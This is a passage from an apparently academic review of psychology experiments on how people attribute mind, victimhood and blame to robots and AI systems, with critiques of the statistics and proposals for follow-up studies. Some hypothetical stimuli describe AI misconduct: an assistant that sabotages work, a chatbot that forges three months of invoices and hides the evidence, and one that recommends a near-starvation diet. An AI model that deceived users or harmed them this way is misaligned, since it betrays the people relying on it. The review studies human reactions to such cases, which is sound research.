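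The other half of typecasting, the loss of patiency, has mixed support. The best evidence is that participants attributed less moral patiency to the saboteur than to an assistant that had done nothing notable, even when Manoli and colleagues controlled for how much participants liked the assistant. But dehumanisation theory predicts the same loss, and so does common sense about desert, since someone can think a saboteur deserves less respect without thinking it any less able to suffer. Only a good deed could separate these explanations from typecasting, and Manoli and colleagues did not include one. The picture experiment did, and the helpful robot seemed more able to feel than the unresponsive one, although typecasting predicts that it would seem less able.

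Dehumanisation theory gives a better account of agency, but the evidence lacks a comparison with a fully neutral robot. Swiderska and Küster conclude that malevolent robots seemed to have less mind than benevolent and neutral ones. But in the text, they compared the attacking robot with one that let a man fall, and in the animation, they compared the kicking robot with one that helped him. The pictures came closest to including a neutral robot, and there the attacking robot did not score significantly lower on any measure of mind.

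People may infer a machine's abilities from its behaviour, which would explain most of these results more simply. A robot that runs to a falling man shows that it noticed the danger, understood it and knew what to do, while one that kicks him for no reason shows only that it can aim. Khamitov and colleagues found a similar explanation for the mugger who robbed someone for fun.

If this explanation is right, clever wrongdoing should have the opposite effect from senseless violence. A chatbot that forges three months of invoices and hides the evidence should seem better at planning and remembering than one that files the invoices correctly, even though people would think it wicked. Dehumanisation theory predicts that it would seem worse at both. Researchers could easily test this with the sabotage story, since the assistant already has a plan and a motive and they would only need to add the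 standard questions about planning, memory and self-control.

### How much a machine has to lose

People see so little feeling in machines that wrongdoing may not reduce the perceived amount much further. Even the unresponsive robot in the picture experiment, which looked human, scored only 2.42 for experience on a scale that starts at 1, so the attacking robot could have scored at most 1.42 points lower. This limit may partly explain why the attacking robot did not score lower at all, but it can't explain why the helpful robot scored higher.

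Machines' ratings have more room to fall when people judge how they should be treated. In Study 2, the AI called Ezal scored 4.89 out of 7 for moral patiency after the neutral act, 3.89 points above the bottom of the scale. Its score was 1.25 points lower after the sabotage, a loss of 32 per cent of those 3.89 points. The human Ezal started 5.45 points above the bottom and lost 1.69 of them, or 31 per cent. The human therefore lost more points but about the same share of participants' moral concern.

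This can be consistent with the low moral patiency scores in the 2025 survey because the questions were different. Ladak and colleagues asked how wrong it would be to harm each system and how much moral concern it deserved, while Manoli and colleagues asked for agreement with statements about respect and treatment. People may agree that an assistant deserves respect because they value good manners or it does its job well, without believing it can feel anything. Sabotage gives them a reason to withdraw that respect. For the chatbot that recommended the near-starvation diet, a question about respect could therefore reveal a loss of concern that a question about pain would miss.

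## Robots shown as victims

In 2015, someone beheaded hitchBOT, a robot that was hitchhiking across the United States as a social experiment, and left it in a Philadelphia park. Many people expressed sympathy for it on social media. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, use the case to illustrate the "harm-made mind", the idea that seeing someone hurt a thing leads people to see a mind in it. If the idea is right, a machine that people normally regard as unfeeling could become a moral patient, at least while someone is attacking it.

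### How harm can suggest a mind

In *The Harm-Made Mind*, Ward, Olsen and Wegner (2013) tested whether people attribute more mind to a victim of deliberate harm. Participants in the four experiments read about a vegetative patient, a robot or a corpse, which someone had either deliberately harmed or done nothing wrong to. In one story, a nurse unplugs the patient's food supply. In another, a scientist stabs a "highly complex social robot" called George with a scalpel. Participants who read about harm attributed more mind to the victim.

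The proposed mechanism is dyadic completion, the search for a missing agent or victim. Someone who sees an attacker but no obvious victim attributes feeling to whatever the attacker stabbed, which Ward and colleagues call an intuitive error. This reverses the usual reasoning, in which people first decide that something can feel and then conclude that it is wrong to hurt it.

Besides attributing suffering to the victims, participants saw them as more capable of self-control and planning, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*. The dyad doesn't require this second attribution, which fits badly with typecasting's prediction that a victim will look less like an agent.

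In a fifth experiment, participants read about Sharon, a conscious adult. They thought she had less mind, and less ability to feel pain, if her boss physically abused her than if the boss behaved normally. Typecasting predicts that the abuse should have made her seem more sensitive to pain. Ward and colleagues conclude that people see less mind in a victim who already seemed to have one, and more in a victim who did not. This describes the two results but doesn't fully explain them. Sharon's ratings may have been too high to rise much further, but that wouldn't explain why they fell.

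### Stabbing George again

Wieringa and colleagues repeated the robot experiment twice, with 429 and 677 participants. Their first experiment reused the original story, in which Dr Richardson, the caretaker of a robot called George, either re-oils its circuits or stabs its sensors. In the story, George also has "surprising emotional capabilities", such as detecting and showing fear. Wieringa and colleagues suspected that this description had strengthened the original effect, so they told half the participants that George had no emotional abilities. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that George could feel pain.

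| Experiment | Description of George | Not harmed | Stabbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Detects and shows emotions | 2.61 | 2.95 |
| First | No emotional abilities | 1.84 | 2.09 |
| Second | Detects and shows emotions | 2.14 | 2.73 |
| Second | No emotional abilities | 1.34 | 1.57 |

The stabbing raised perceived pain by about 0.3 points in the first experiment and 0.4 in the second. The emotional description raised it by 0.8 and 1.0 points, more than twice as much. Even the highest average was well below the midpoint of 4, so participants generally still disagreed that George could feel pain.

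The second experiment also removed a possible human victim. In the original story, Dr Richardson stabs George because he envies the robot's creator, so readers might have been responding to the harm to the creator, whose work is being ruined. In the new version, Dr Richardson built George himself and stabs it because he is bored with maintaining it. The stabbing still raised perceived pain, which suggests that readers were not simply reacting to the harm to another scientist.

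However, the stabbing made no overall difference to George's score on a general scale of mind, which changed by only −0.05 points in the first experiment and −0.01 in the second. Wieringa and colleagues used a mediation analysis to split each change into a part that passes through perceived pain and a remainder:

- First experiment: −0.05 = 0.13 − 0.18
- Second experiment: −0.01 = 0.20 − 0.21

They interpret the positive part as participants seeing a mind in the robot because it was harmed, and the negative remainder as participants dehumanising it, perhaps to justify the attack.

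A simpler explanation is that the remainder comes from comparing participants who gave George the same pain rating but differed in how sceptical they were about robots. Suppose one person gives a stabbed George a 2 for pain but would have given an unharmed George a 1, while another gives an unharmed George a 2. The first person is more sceptical and will probably also give George lower ratings for joy and pride. The remainder could therefore be negative even if the stabbing changed only the pain ratings. George's perceived agency also hardly changed, so these experiments support neither the gain that Ward and colleagues found nor the loss that typecasting predicts.

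The stabbing had a much larger effect on how participants saw Dr Richardson, explaining roughly 36 and 22 per cent of the variance in how kind and helpful they thought he was, but only 1 and 2 per cent of the variance in how much pain they thought George could feel. They judged the stabbing clearly wrong, at 2.33 and 2.72 on a scale from 1 (extremely wrong) to 7 (extremely right). George's emotional abilities made no significant difference to this judgment. People can evidently condemn an attack on a robot without believing that the robot suffers. The woman's sister might likewise feel nothing for the chatbot but still find it ugly to scream at one, and think less of the woman for doing so.

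### A burn, a taser and a flower

The stories about George combine an injury with an attacker's ill will, either of which might make George look like a victim. Küster and Swiderska used pictures to separate the two. Each of their 253 participants saw a human or robotic avatar with a neutral expression. The avatar either had a burn on its face or was uninjured, and a hand either pointed a taser at it or offered it a flower.

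The table shows ratings from 1 to 7, averaged over the taser and flower pictures. The mind score combines questions about feelings and consciousness.

| Avatar | Perceived pain | Mind | Participants' empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, uninjured | 2.06 | 2.13 | 2.65 |
| Robot, burned | 2.61 | 2.35 | 3.19 |
| Human, uninjured | 4.65 | 4.12 | 4.32 |
| Human, burned | 5.64 | 4.90 | 4.93 |

Overall, the burn significantly raised all three ratings. Küster and Swiderska found no significant difference between the two avatars in the size of these increases, and conclude that visible harm affects ratings of both similarly. But the mind score rose by 0.78 points for the human and only 0.22 for the robot. If participants were spread evenly, about 63 people saw each version of the robot, and a difference of 0.22 between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The increase for the human also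 contradicts the result for Sharon.

The burn seemed to increase empathy for the robot almost as much as for the human (0.54 points versus 0.61). So participants may have felt a little sorrier for the injured robot without being much more inclined to think it had a mind.

In a mediation analysis, perceived pain and empathy together accounted for the whole effect of the burn on perceived mind, in roughly equal parts. This suggests that viewers see the burn, think it hurts, feel for the avatar and then attribute a mind to it. The ratings can't establish that order, though, because participants gave them all in the same questionnaire. Some of the questions about mind were also about fear and feelings, so the pain and mind scores partly measure the same belief.

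The intention behind the act had no significant direct effect on perceived mind, pain or empathy. People judged the robot facing a taser to be about as able to feel as the robot receiving a flower. In a follow-up with 28 participants, everyone recognised both objects and nearly everyone understood the intentions behind them, so misunderstanding the pictures doesn't explain the result. The result is compatible with dyadic completion, because a kind act needs a recipient just as a cruel act needs a victim. But the experiment included no picture of an avatar alone, so it can't show whether either act raised perceived mind.

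Intention did affect dehumanisation scores, which were about 5.1 for the robot facing the taser and 4.1 for the robot offered the flower. The questions included whether the avatar was an object or a means to an end, so some participants may have been describing how the person with the taser was treating it, rather than how they saw it themselves. When Küster and Swiderska controlled for pain and empathy in an exploratory analysis, avatars offered a flower scored slightly higher on mind than those facing a taser (3.55 against 3.25), and dehumanisation accounted for the difference.

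Participants judged threatening a robot with a taser to be less wrong than threatening a human with one. On a scale from wrong to right, they rated the threat at 3.63 for the robot, close to the midpoint, and 2.29 for the human.

### Repairing a robot

If dyadic completion applies to kind acts, helping a robot should make it seem more able to feel pleasure. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017) asked 129 people to imagine that a relative's humanlike housework robot had broken down. In half of the stories, either the participant ("you") or the relative repaired it, and in the other half, one of them just moved it to the next room.

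Participants who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it was more capable of pleasure than participants who imagined moving it did. They also attributed more moral rights to it and were more reluctant to throw it away, though no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. A repair by the relative had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

Tanibe and colleagues interpret this as dyadic completion for a good deed, and suggest it was stronger for people in the helper's role because they were more aware of their own good intentions. But someone watching a repair also sees a helper and something that receives help. If a missing patient is enough to make people perceive a mind, the effect should also have appeared when the relative did the repair. Attachment may explain part of the result, since people can grow attached to something they have repaired. But they can do so without thinking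 it has feelings, so attachment alone would not explain why participants thought the robot could feel pleasure.

### When the victim fights back

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared identical abuse of a human and a robot. They used footage from Corridor Digital, a company that had filmed people bullying an actor and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot modeled on Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Participants watched either the version with the man or the version with the robot. In 14 clips, the bullies insult, taunt and kick the victim, and one of them shoots at it. In two final clips, the victim fights back.

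Bartneck and Keijsers analysed 127 responses after excluding people who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic. Participants rated each clip on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") to 7 ("required"). Ratings averaged 2.53 for abuse of the robot and 2.40 for abuse of the man, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not statistically significant, and given the margin of error, a true difference of more than about 0.4 points is unlikely.

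Participants judged the robot more harshly than the man for fighting back. They rated the acceptability of the robot's retaliation at 2.99 ("frowned upon") and the man's at 3.74 (close to "discretionary"). They thought the same blows were more abusive when they came from the robot, and this accounted for the difference in acceptability.

Bartneck and Keijsers suggest that people may think robots deserve protection from harm but have no right to defend themselves. They compare this to the common view that animals are property but their owners must not mistreat them. People might also expect a robot to be too rational to retaliate, or find it threatening because of films about robot uprisings.

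The similar ratings for abuse don't prove that participants saw the robot as a victim, because they may just have disapproved of bullying. Bartneck and Keijsers consider this explanation less likely because participants judged aggression towards humans and robots differently in the final clips. But the target in those clips is always human and only the attacker changes, so the clips can't show how people judge an attack on a robot. The experiments with George suggest that disapproval of the bullies may explain much of the result.

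If moral typecasting makes victims seem less responsible, 14 clips of abuse should have made participants more lenient toward the robot when it retaliated. They were less lenient toward it than toward the man. Either they had never seen the robot as much of a victim, or they stopped treating it as one once it hit someone. A version in which the robot attacks without provocation would help test whether the abuse had any effect. If participants judged that attack more harshly than the retaliation, the abuse must have made them somewhat more lenient, even if less than they would be toward a human.

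The experiment shows that people can condemn the abuse of a robot and then, within about ten minutes, condemn the robot for its response. The chatbot in the weight-loss case apologised when the woman shouted at it. If it had insulted her instead, her sister might have forgiven it less readily than she would have forgiven a human dietician.

### Feeling machines can be unnerving

Even when people think a machine can feel, they may find it disturbing rather than pitiable. Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, proposed that this explains the "uncanny valley", the unease that very humanlike robots can provoke. They first showed people a 12-second video of a robot called Kaspar, showing either its humanlike face or only the wiring at its back. Those who saw the face found Kaspar more unnerving (1.77 against 1.32 on a five-point scale) and more capable of feeling, but no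 more capable of planning and self-control.

Kaspar's face might have been creepy for other reasons, so in a second experiment, 45 participants read about the Delta-Cray, a supercomputer with no humanlike body.

| Description of the computer | Perceived experience | Unease |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful but otherwise normal | 1.03 | 1.22 |
| Able to plan and control itself | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Able to feel hunger, fear and other emotions | 4.53 | 3.27 |

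Participants were uneasy about machines that had feelings but hardly minded machines that could plan and control themselves. In a third experiment, they were more uneasy about a man who could not feel pain, pleasure or fear (2.88) than about a normal man (1.88) or one who could not plan (1.98). Gray and Wegner conclude that people find it unnerving when a machine has feelings or a human lacks them, because both violate basic expectations. If so, the unease may have weakened since 2012 among people who talk to emotionally expressive chatbots every day.

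The experiments did not test whether unease replaces pity. Nobody harmed the Delta-Cray, and Gray and Wegner did not ask participants whether they felt sorry for it. Someone could find it creepy that a computer feels fear and still think that frightening the computer is cruel.

### Anger at the people in the video

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at unease and moral emotion together. They showed each of 201 participants one of three videos, all about 35 seconds long. In one, a person breaks the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In the others, people kick and push a two-legged robot or a humanoid one. Participants rated their feelings afterwards, and software counted their brief angry expressions through their webcams.

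| Robot | Anger | Guilt | Angry expressions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | 3.04 | 2.70 | 0.01 |
| Two-legged | 4.19 | 3.46 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | 4.12 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

The two-legged robot was the eeriest on average and drew the most angry expressions. Yang and colleagues conclude that uncanniness can heighten the urge to protect a robot. But participants rated its eeriness only after watching people abuse it, so their ratings may partly reflect how unpleasant the scene was. The videos also showed different kinds of abuse. The spider robot lost its legs and still provoked the least anger, so severity is unlikely to explain the difference, but the laughter and taunting in the other two videos might.

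Participants' anger would be evidence that they saw the robot as a victim if they were angry on its behalf, but their comments suggest a mixture of reasons. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports written answers from what appears to be the same group of participants. One sympathized with the robot, writing, "I felt bad for the poor little dude." Another worried about how the bully might treat others, asking, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Others objected to the mistreatment of expensive property. Many who saw the spider-like robot thought of it as just a machine, and one who felt bad for it called the feeling irrational.

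Customers who see someone mistreat a service robot may either feel empathy or become uncivil themselves, according to research by Tae-Shik Gong summarised in Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment* (2026). Their response depends partly on how humanlike the robot is and how important morality is to their sense of self.

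In later experiments by Wieringa, people who shook a robot were more likely to feel guilty when it made a crying sound or enlarged its eyes to look sad, according to Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*. A chatbot without a face can still describe distress in words.

### Sympathy without a body

Most of these victims have a face or limbs that an attacker can damage. The four systems with the highest moral patiency in the survey of 14 AI systems, including the robot puppy Jennie, also had physical bodies. This doesn't show that sympathy requires a body, because machines with bodies also tend to look more like people or animals.

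*Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) more directly compares aggressive and neutral behaviour towards a robot, a smart speaker and a tablet. Average sympathy was 4.04 for the robot, 3.73 for the speaker and 3.07 for the tablet. The robot and the speaker did not differ significantly, and both received more sympathy than the tablet. A humanlike body is therefore probably not essential for sympathy. A physical object may still matter, since participants thought the devices were more mistreated when the behaviour was physical as well as audible (4.32) than when it was only audible (3.78).

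People can also imagine wronging a machine without touching it. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, asked 442 Americans to describe moral and immoral ways to treat a robot. Besides damage to its body, they mentioned corrupting its information and denying that it was a person. Someone could do either to a chatbot. Because Banks asked for examples, the answers show what participants could imagine rather than what would upset them.

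*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) comes closest to measuring sympathy for a chatbot. Participants worked on a task with a chatbot that made mistakes and then explained them. They felt more empathy for the chatbot, and were more willing to help it, when it had a human identity and expressed emotion. People can therefore feel sympathy for a chatbot that makes mistakes, but an error in a shared task is not a moral wrong, so it would not make the chatbot a moral agent in the sense that typecasting requires.

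Nobody mistreated the chatbot in that experiment, and the humanlike version also used non-verbal expression, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of text. None of these studies measured pity for a text-only chatbot under attack. The Delta-Cray results show that a written description can persuade people that a computer feels, but the experimenters presented that description as fact. When a chatbot types "that hurt", the claim comes from the chatbot itself, and readers may not believe it.

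A study could use the weight-loss case to test how much a voice or a body adds to sympathy. Participants would read or hear the woman direct the same insults at a text chatbot, a voice assistant or a robot, each replying in identical words. The researchers would then compare how sorry participants feel for each machine.

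## Blame for an AI described as humanlike

Participants who read that the robot George could detect and show emotions were more inclined to think it could feel pain. Human qualities can therefore help people see a machine as a victim. But people who see a machine as something like a person may also hold it responsible like one when it does harm.

Joo begins with a case from 2020, when Stanford Medical Center put only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians on its first list for Covid-19 vaccines but included some administrators and remote workers. The hospital's leaders apologised but attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", and some of the protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo worries that leaders could escape blame this way, especially if the public thinks of the AI as having a mind.

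### Blaming Mia, Tay and Tony

In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three of five stories based on real incidents. In one, a man asks Mia, the AI in a photo app, to find pictures of gorillas, and it returns photos of his African American friends. In the others, an AI shows violent videos to children, discriminates against disabled people, puts high-status people first for vaccines or censors important news. Participants divided responsibility by percentage among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. They also rated the AI's agency (awareness, planning and intentional decisions) and experience (emotions and personality) from 1 to 7.

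Participants assigned the AI 7.78 per cent of the responsibility, the programmer 40.48, the company 34.83 and the government 16.90. They saw little mind in the AI, rating it on average 2.54 for agency and 1.57 for experience. But those who saw more feeling in it held it more responsible. Each extra point of experience went with 4.09 more percentage points of responsibility, and each extra point of agency with 0.97. Experience was still about three times as strong a predictor as agency after adjusting for the smaller variation in experience ratings.

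Only two questions measured experience, and one of them asked about personality, which is not quite a feeling. Participants also rated the mind of the AI, Mia, after reading what it had done, so someone who already blamed Mia could have rated its mind higher to make sense of that blame.

Joo therefore changed the descriptions in the second study. Half of the 163 participants read about an AI called Tay, "a tall 30-year-old male" who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves Star Wars. The others read about an AI without these details. This time, participants rated how much each party was at fault on separate scales from 1 to 7. The humanlike description raised the AI's rating from 2.36 to 3.03, which is below the midpoint and about half the programmer's rating.

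Participants liked, trusted and felt threatened by the AI about as much in one version as in the other. Joo infers from this that people can hold an AI more responsible without feeling more negative about it, whereas they might feel more negative about a human wrongdoer. This fits earlier evidence that blame for machines is often a detached judgment, but Joo did not ask participants about anger.

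The stories in the first two studies said little about the people behind the AI, a weakness the third study addressed. Its 101 participants read about a video company whose AI had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. The story also described a programmer called Hana and a management team that shared the final decisions with the algorithm. The humanlike version named the AI Tony and described it as "a fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, has "situational awareness" and can make intentional decisions. Participants assigned Tony 10.20 per cent of the responsibility, compared with 5.82 per cent for the plain AI.

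This increase is roughly in line with the first study, in which each additional point of perceived mind was associated with 3.81 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI. The description of Tony raised perceived mind by 0.84 points, so the expected increase was 3.2 percentage points, compared with an actual increase of 4.4.

However, Joo's third study used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. With the more common two-tailed tests, the p-values for the AI's increase in blame and the company's decrease would both be between 0.08 and 0.09, so neither change would be statistically significant. The second study is better evidence that a humanlike description raises blame for an AI, because its result was significant in a two-tailed test.

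### Why the company lost blame in only two of the studies

Joo found signs of scapegoating in the first and third studies, where the shares of responsibility had to add up to 100 per cent, but not in the second, where participants rated each party separately. The table shows each party's average with the plain description, then with the humanlike one. The middle column shows the second study's ratings as shares of their total.

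| Party | Study 2: fault rating (1–7) | Study 2: as a share of the total | Study 3: share given by participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 → 3.03 | 12.6% → 14.8% | 5.82% → 10.20% |
| Programmer | 5.78 → 6.13 | 30.8% → 30.0% | 22.54% → 25.37% |
| Company | 5.63 → 6.04 | 30.0% → 29.6% | 29.46% → 23.20% |
| Government | 5.02 → 5.23 | 26.7% → 25.6% | 11.16% → 11.10% |
| AI management team | Not included | Not included | 31.02% → 30.14% |

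In the second study, the fault ratings of the company, the programmer and the government all rose slightly, though no increase was statistically significant. Their shares of the total still fell, because the AI's rating rose by a larger proportion.

Joo suggests that participants found it harder to distinguish the parties' roles when they rated each party separately. But they rated the AI far below the others, so they could evidently tell it apart from the humans. The simpler explanation is that when blame must add up to a fixed total, giving more to the AI leaves less for the company, which looks like scapegoating even when nobody thinks better of the company.

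The fixed total can't explain the whole result, though. In the third study, the AI's share of the blame rose by 4.4 points. If the other parties' shares had fallen proportionally, the company's would have dropped by about 1.4 points, but it dropped by 6.3, while the share of Hana, the programmer, rose by 2.8. Joo argues that a company's complicated structure makes it easier to excuse than a programmer, whose part in building the AI is clear. That may be right, but the margin of error on the company's drop is about 7 points either way, so the extra drop could also be due to chance.

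The first study showed a similar pattern, with the company's share 2.95 percentage points lower for each extra point of perceived mind. For perceived experience alone, the article reports a coefficient of 4.09 for the company and describes it as higher responsibility. But this coefficient and its standard error are identical to the AI's, and a positive value conflicts with the correlation of −0.23 between perceived experience and the company's share. The supplementary table's title also refers to "decreased blame on company". The true coefficient is therefore probably negative, but its size is unclear.

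Blame can also move between parties when no AI is involved, so a junior employee, like an AI, may be a convenient scapegoat for a company. In the third study by Meier and colleagues, when participants blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less, whether that agent was a human or a machine.

### "Dr. A.I. made an error"

Joo's second study changed the wording of the decision as well as Tay's hobbies. In the plain version, an "AI-powered program was used to determine the order" of vaccinations, while in the humanlike version, "Tay determined the order". The second wording makes the AI the one who acts, and this alone might raise blame.

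In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) gave 122 students a story about Dr. A.I., a language model that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people go to hospital and one dies. The story had two versions that differed only in wording. In one, "Dr. A.I. made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I., and the company appears as the creator of a tool. Students rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on separate scales from 1 to 100.

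The wording made almost no difference to the AI's average rating, which was 49.89 when the AI was described as acting and 49.14 when it was described as a tool. But in their statistical model, Petersen and Almor found that describing the AI as acting raised its responsibility among students who were less familiar with AI. Students who were more familiar may already have had a settled idea of what a language model is, so one sentence was less likely to change it. Ratings also varied widely, with 16 students giving the AI a zero and 11 giving it 100.

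Petersen and Almor also report that students held the company less responsible when the wording presented the AI as the one acting. This would be scapegoating without a fixed total of blame, but the evidence is confusing. The company's average rating was slightly higher in that version (72.07 against 69.29). The test statistics for the wording also have the same sign for the company and the AI, although Petersen and Almor interpret the company's as a fall in responsibility and the AI's as a rise. This experiment is therefore not convincing evidence that a company can reduce its blame through its choice of words.

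Describing an AI as an agent also affects how people assign responsibility when no harm is involved. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, participants who read about the AI as a humanlike artist assigned it more responsibility for the art than those who read about it as a tool used by a human artist.

### An assistant that enjoys a breeze

Joo's descriptions raised perceived agency and experience together, so we can't tell which of the two increased blame. In the second study, agency rose by 0.81 points and experience by 0.58. In the third, agency rose by 0.74 and experience by 0.98. Tony's guitar suggests feelings, and his intentional decisions suggest agency, but no participant read about one without the other.

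*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* reports four experiments, with 2,702 Americans in total, that separately varied two similar qualities, autonomy (governing oneself) and sentience (being able to sense and feel). All the participants read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations and looks things up. The autonomous Corion turns itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind instead. The sentient Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards.

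The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256 people) varied only sentience. The table shows how much each description raised participants' ratings on scales from 0 to 100.

| Description | Perceived autonomy | Perceived sentience | General perception of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous rather than not | +63 | +30 | +28 |
| Sentient rather than not | +37 | +63 | +45 |

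People who learned that Corion sets its own goals also inferred that it could feel, and those who learned that it could feel inferred even more strongly that it governed itself. Joo's participants may have made a similar inference, so telling them that Tony makes intentional decisions could have raised his perceived experience even without the guitar.

Participants in the third and fourth experiments (741 and 1,451 people) all learned whether Corion had each quality. This left them less to infer, and describing one quality had a much smaller effect on how they perceived the other, though the effect didn't disappear. Using all four combinations also allowed a fairer comparison of how the two qualities affect moral concern and fear.

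Autonomy and sentience each increased moral consideration, which the researchers measured with statements such as "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". In the largest experiment, an AI with both qualities did not clearly receive more consideration than an AI with just one. Autonomy also made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience did so only in the second experiment, where participants didn't know whether Corion was autonomous. They may have imagined that a sentient Corion was also autonomous and feared it for that reason.

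Autonomy therefore made Corion seem more able to feel. This doesn't contradict moral typecasting, because Corion had done nothing right or wrong. The questions about moral consideration and harm were about AIs in general, so they don't show exactly how participants felt about Corion.

Every participant in these experiments read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working, but the researchers did not ask whether Corion deserved this. Adding that question would show whether autonomy or sentience makes an AI seem more blameworthy, which Joo's studies could not show.

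### Losing money to a robot

Participants in all these studies judged an AI in a story. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Kawai, Miyake and colleagues (2023) instead had 48 young Japanese adults lose out in a real game, which they played against a woman, a small robot called Sota and a computer in random order.

In each of ten rounds, each player chose to ask for more money or give way. If only one asked, that player got 100 yen and the other got 20. If both asked, they each lost 10 yen, and if both gave way, neither got anything. The researchers told participants, falsely, that earlier players had averaged 500 yen. But every partner asked for more in six of the ten rounds, so a participant who always asked for more would have earned only 340 yen. Participants then rated how responsible they and their partner were for the disappointing result.

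Participants who saw more experience in the robot gave it more responsibility relative to themselves (correlation 0.34), while those who saw more agency in it gave it less (−0.43). The second result is the opposite of what one would expect from the link between agency and blame. Kawai and colleagues suggest that it was unclear who had caused the poor result, and that participants doubted a clever robot had. In Joo's stories, by contrast, it was clear what the AI had done.

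The sister of the woman who fainted on a chatbot's diet plan might therefore react differently depending on what she knows. If she has read the plan, she may judge a competent chatbot more harshly because she thinks it should have known better. If she suspects that the woman misread the plan, a reputation for competence may protect the chatbot from blame.

In these ratings, morality grouped with pain, fear and joy under experience, whereas the 2007 survey placed it under agency. People who gave the robot a high score for experience were therefore partly saying that it could tell right from wrong, which might be the real reason they held it responsible. The correlations for the computer were in the same directions but were weaker and not statistically significant. With only 48 participants, the study can't show that people treat robots and computers differently.

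### Why feeling might increase blame

Joo argues that an agent cannot grasp what its actions do to people unless it understands and values their feelings. On this view, a chatbot that recommends 500 calories a day has made an error if it knows only that 500 calories is a small number, but is callous if it understands hunger. The woman's sister would have more reason to blame the chatbot that understands hunger, even if the two were equally good at planning.

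People who think an AI has feelings can also see it as having a motive. Kawai and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the robot kept asking for money because it wanted to, and so judged it selfish. They also mention the less rational possibility that people blame a robot with emotions because its emotions make them uneasy. Joo's second study gives this little support, since participants did not find the humanlike AI more threatening or less likeable.

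Another reason may be that blaming an AI seems more worthwhile if it appears able to mind being blamed. According to *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings increasing punishment satisfaction and apology effectiveness*, a chief executive similarly makes a company seem more able to feel and suffer, and people then find punishing it more satisfying. But Joo measured judgments of fault, not satisfaction with punishment.

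All of these explanations conflict with typecasting and with Gray and Wegner's study, in which a car thief seemed more responsible when he was less sensitive to pain. In Joo's first study, Kawai and colleagues' game and the regression across 14 AI systems, machines instead seemed more responsible when they seemed more able to feel.

Part of the conflict may come from what the researchers asked. Gray and Wegner were interested in sensitivity to pain, whereas Joo asked about emotions and personality. A baby is easily hurt but doesn't understand other people, while an adult can understand other people well and be hard to hurt. Being easily hurt makes someone seem like a victim, and understanding other people makes them seem like a culprit, but a single experience score can include both qualities.

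People also assume that an adult car thief understands what it is like to lose a car, so extra sensitivity gives them no new information about his guilt. They don't assume that an AI has this understanding. Joo's participants saw hardly any experience in the AI, and those who rated it slightly higher could have been just beginning to see it as capable of understanding harm at all. If so, the trade-off that typecasting predicts might still appear for machines that people see as very sensitive.

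An experiment could separate these ideas by describing the diet chatbot in three ways. The first version understands what hunger is like for a person but can't suffer, the second can suffer but doesn't understand anyone else's feelings, and the third can do neither. If blame depends on understanding harm, people should blame the first version most. If typecasting is right, they should blame the second less than the third.

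### Advice against humanlike presentation

Several researchers advise designers to be careful about making AI seem human, especially where mistakes would be serious. After the experiments with Corion, the researchers suggested that designers could make chatbots use fewer personal pronouns and human conversational habits, and warned against misleading users about what a chatbot can do. Joo wants to prevent companies from using AI as a scapegoat.

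Scapegoating is the weaker reason for this advice. People assigned Tony's company less responsibility only when they had to divide a fixed total, and even then the company received more than twice as much as Tony. The advice makes more sense where people have to make such a division, as jurors may when they apportion fault.

A better reason is that users may trust a humanlike AI's moral judgment too much. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people, mostly students in Malaysia aged 18 to 20, to imagine consulting a chatbot such as ChatGPT about dilemmas over abortion, sexual consent or conflicts with their religion. More than half of those surveyed already used chatbots for personal advice.

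Respondents who found chatbots more humanlike and lively saw them as more autonomous, and those who saw them as more autonomous thought them better able to make moral judgments. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend presenting humanlike, lively chatbots as tools for reflection, with clear disclaimers and prompts to consult trusted people or professionals about serious decisions. Liew and colleagues also want chatbots to challenge users' assumptions, because respondents saw likeable chatbots as more moral whether or not the chatbots seemed autonomous.

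The survey gives this advice only modest support. A respondent who found chatbots one standard deviation more humanlike would be expected, through this route, to rate them 0.04 standard deviations higher on morality. The corresponding figure for liveliness was 0.09. The researchers also dropped the statement that chatbots "communicate in a humanlike manner" because it fitted poorly with the rest of the scale, so their measure of humanlikeness leaves out the most obvious example. The study didn't show respondents a disclaimer or have them talk to a chatbot, so it can't show whether the recommended changes would work.

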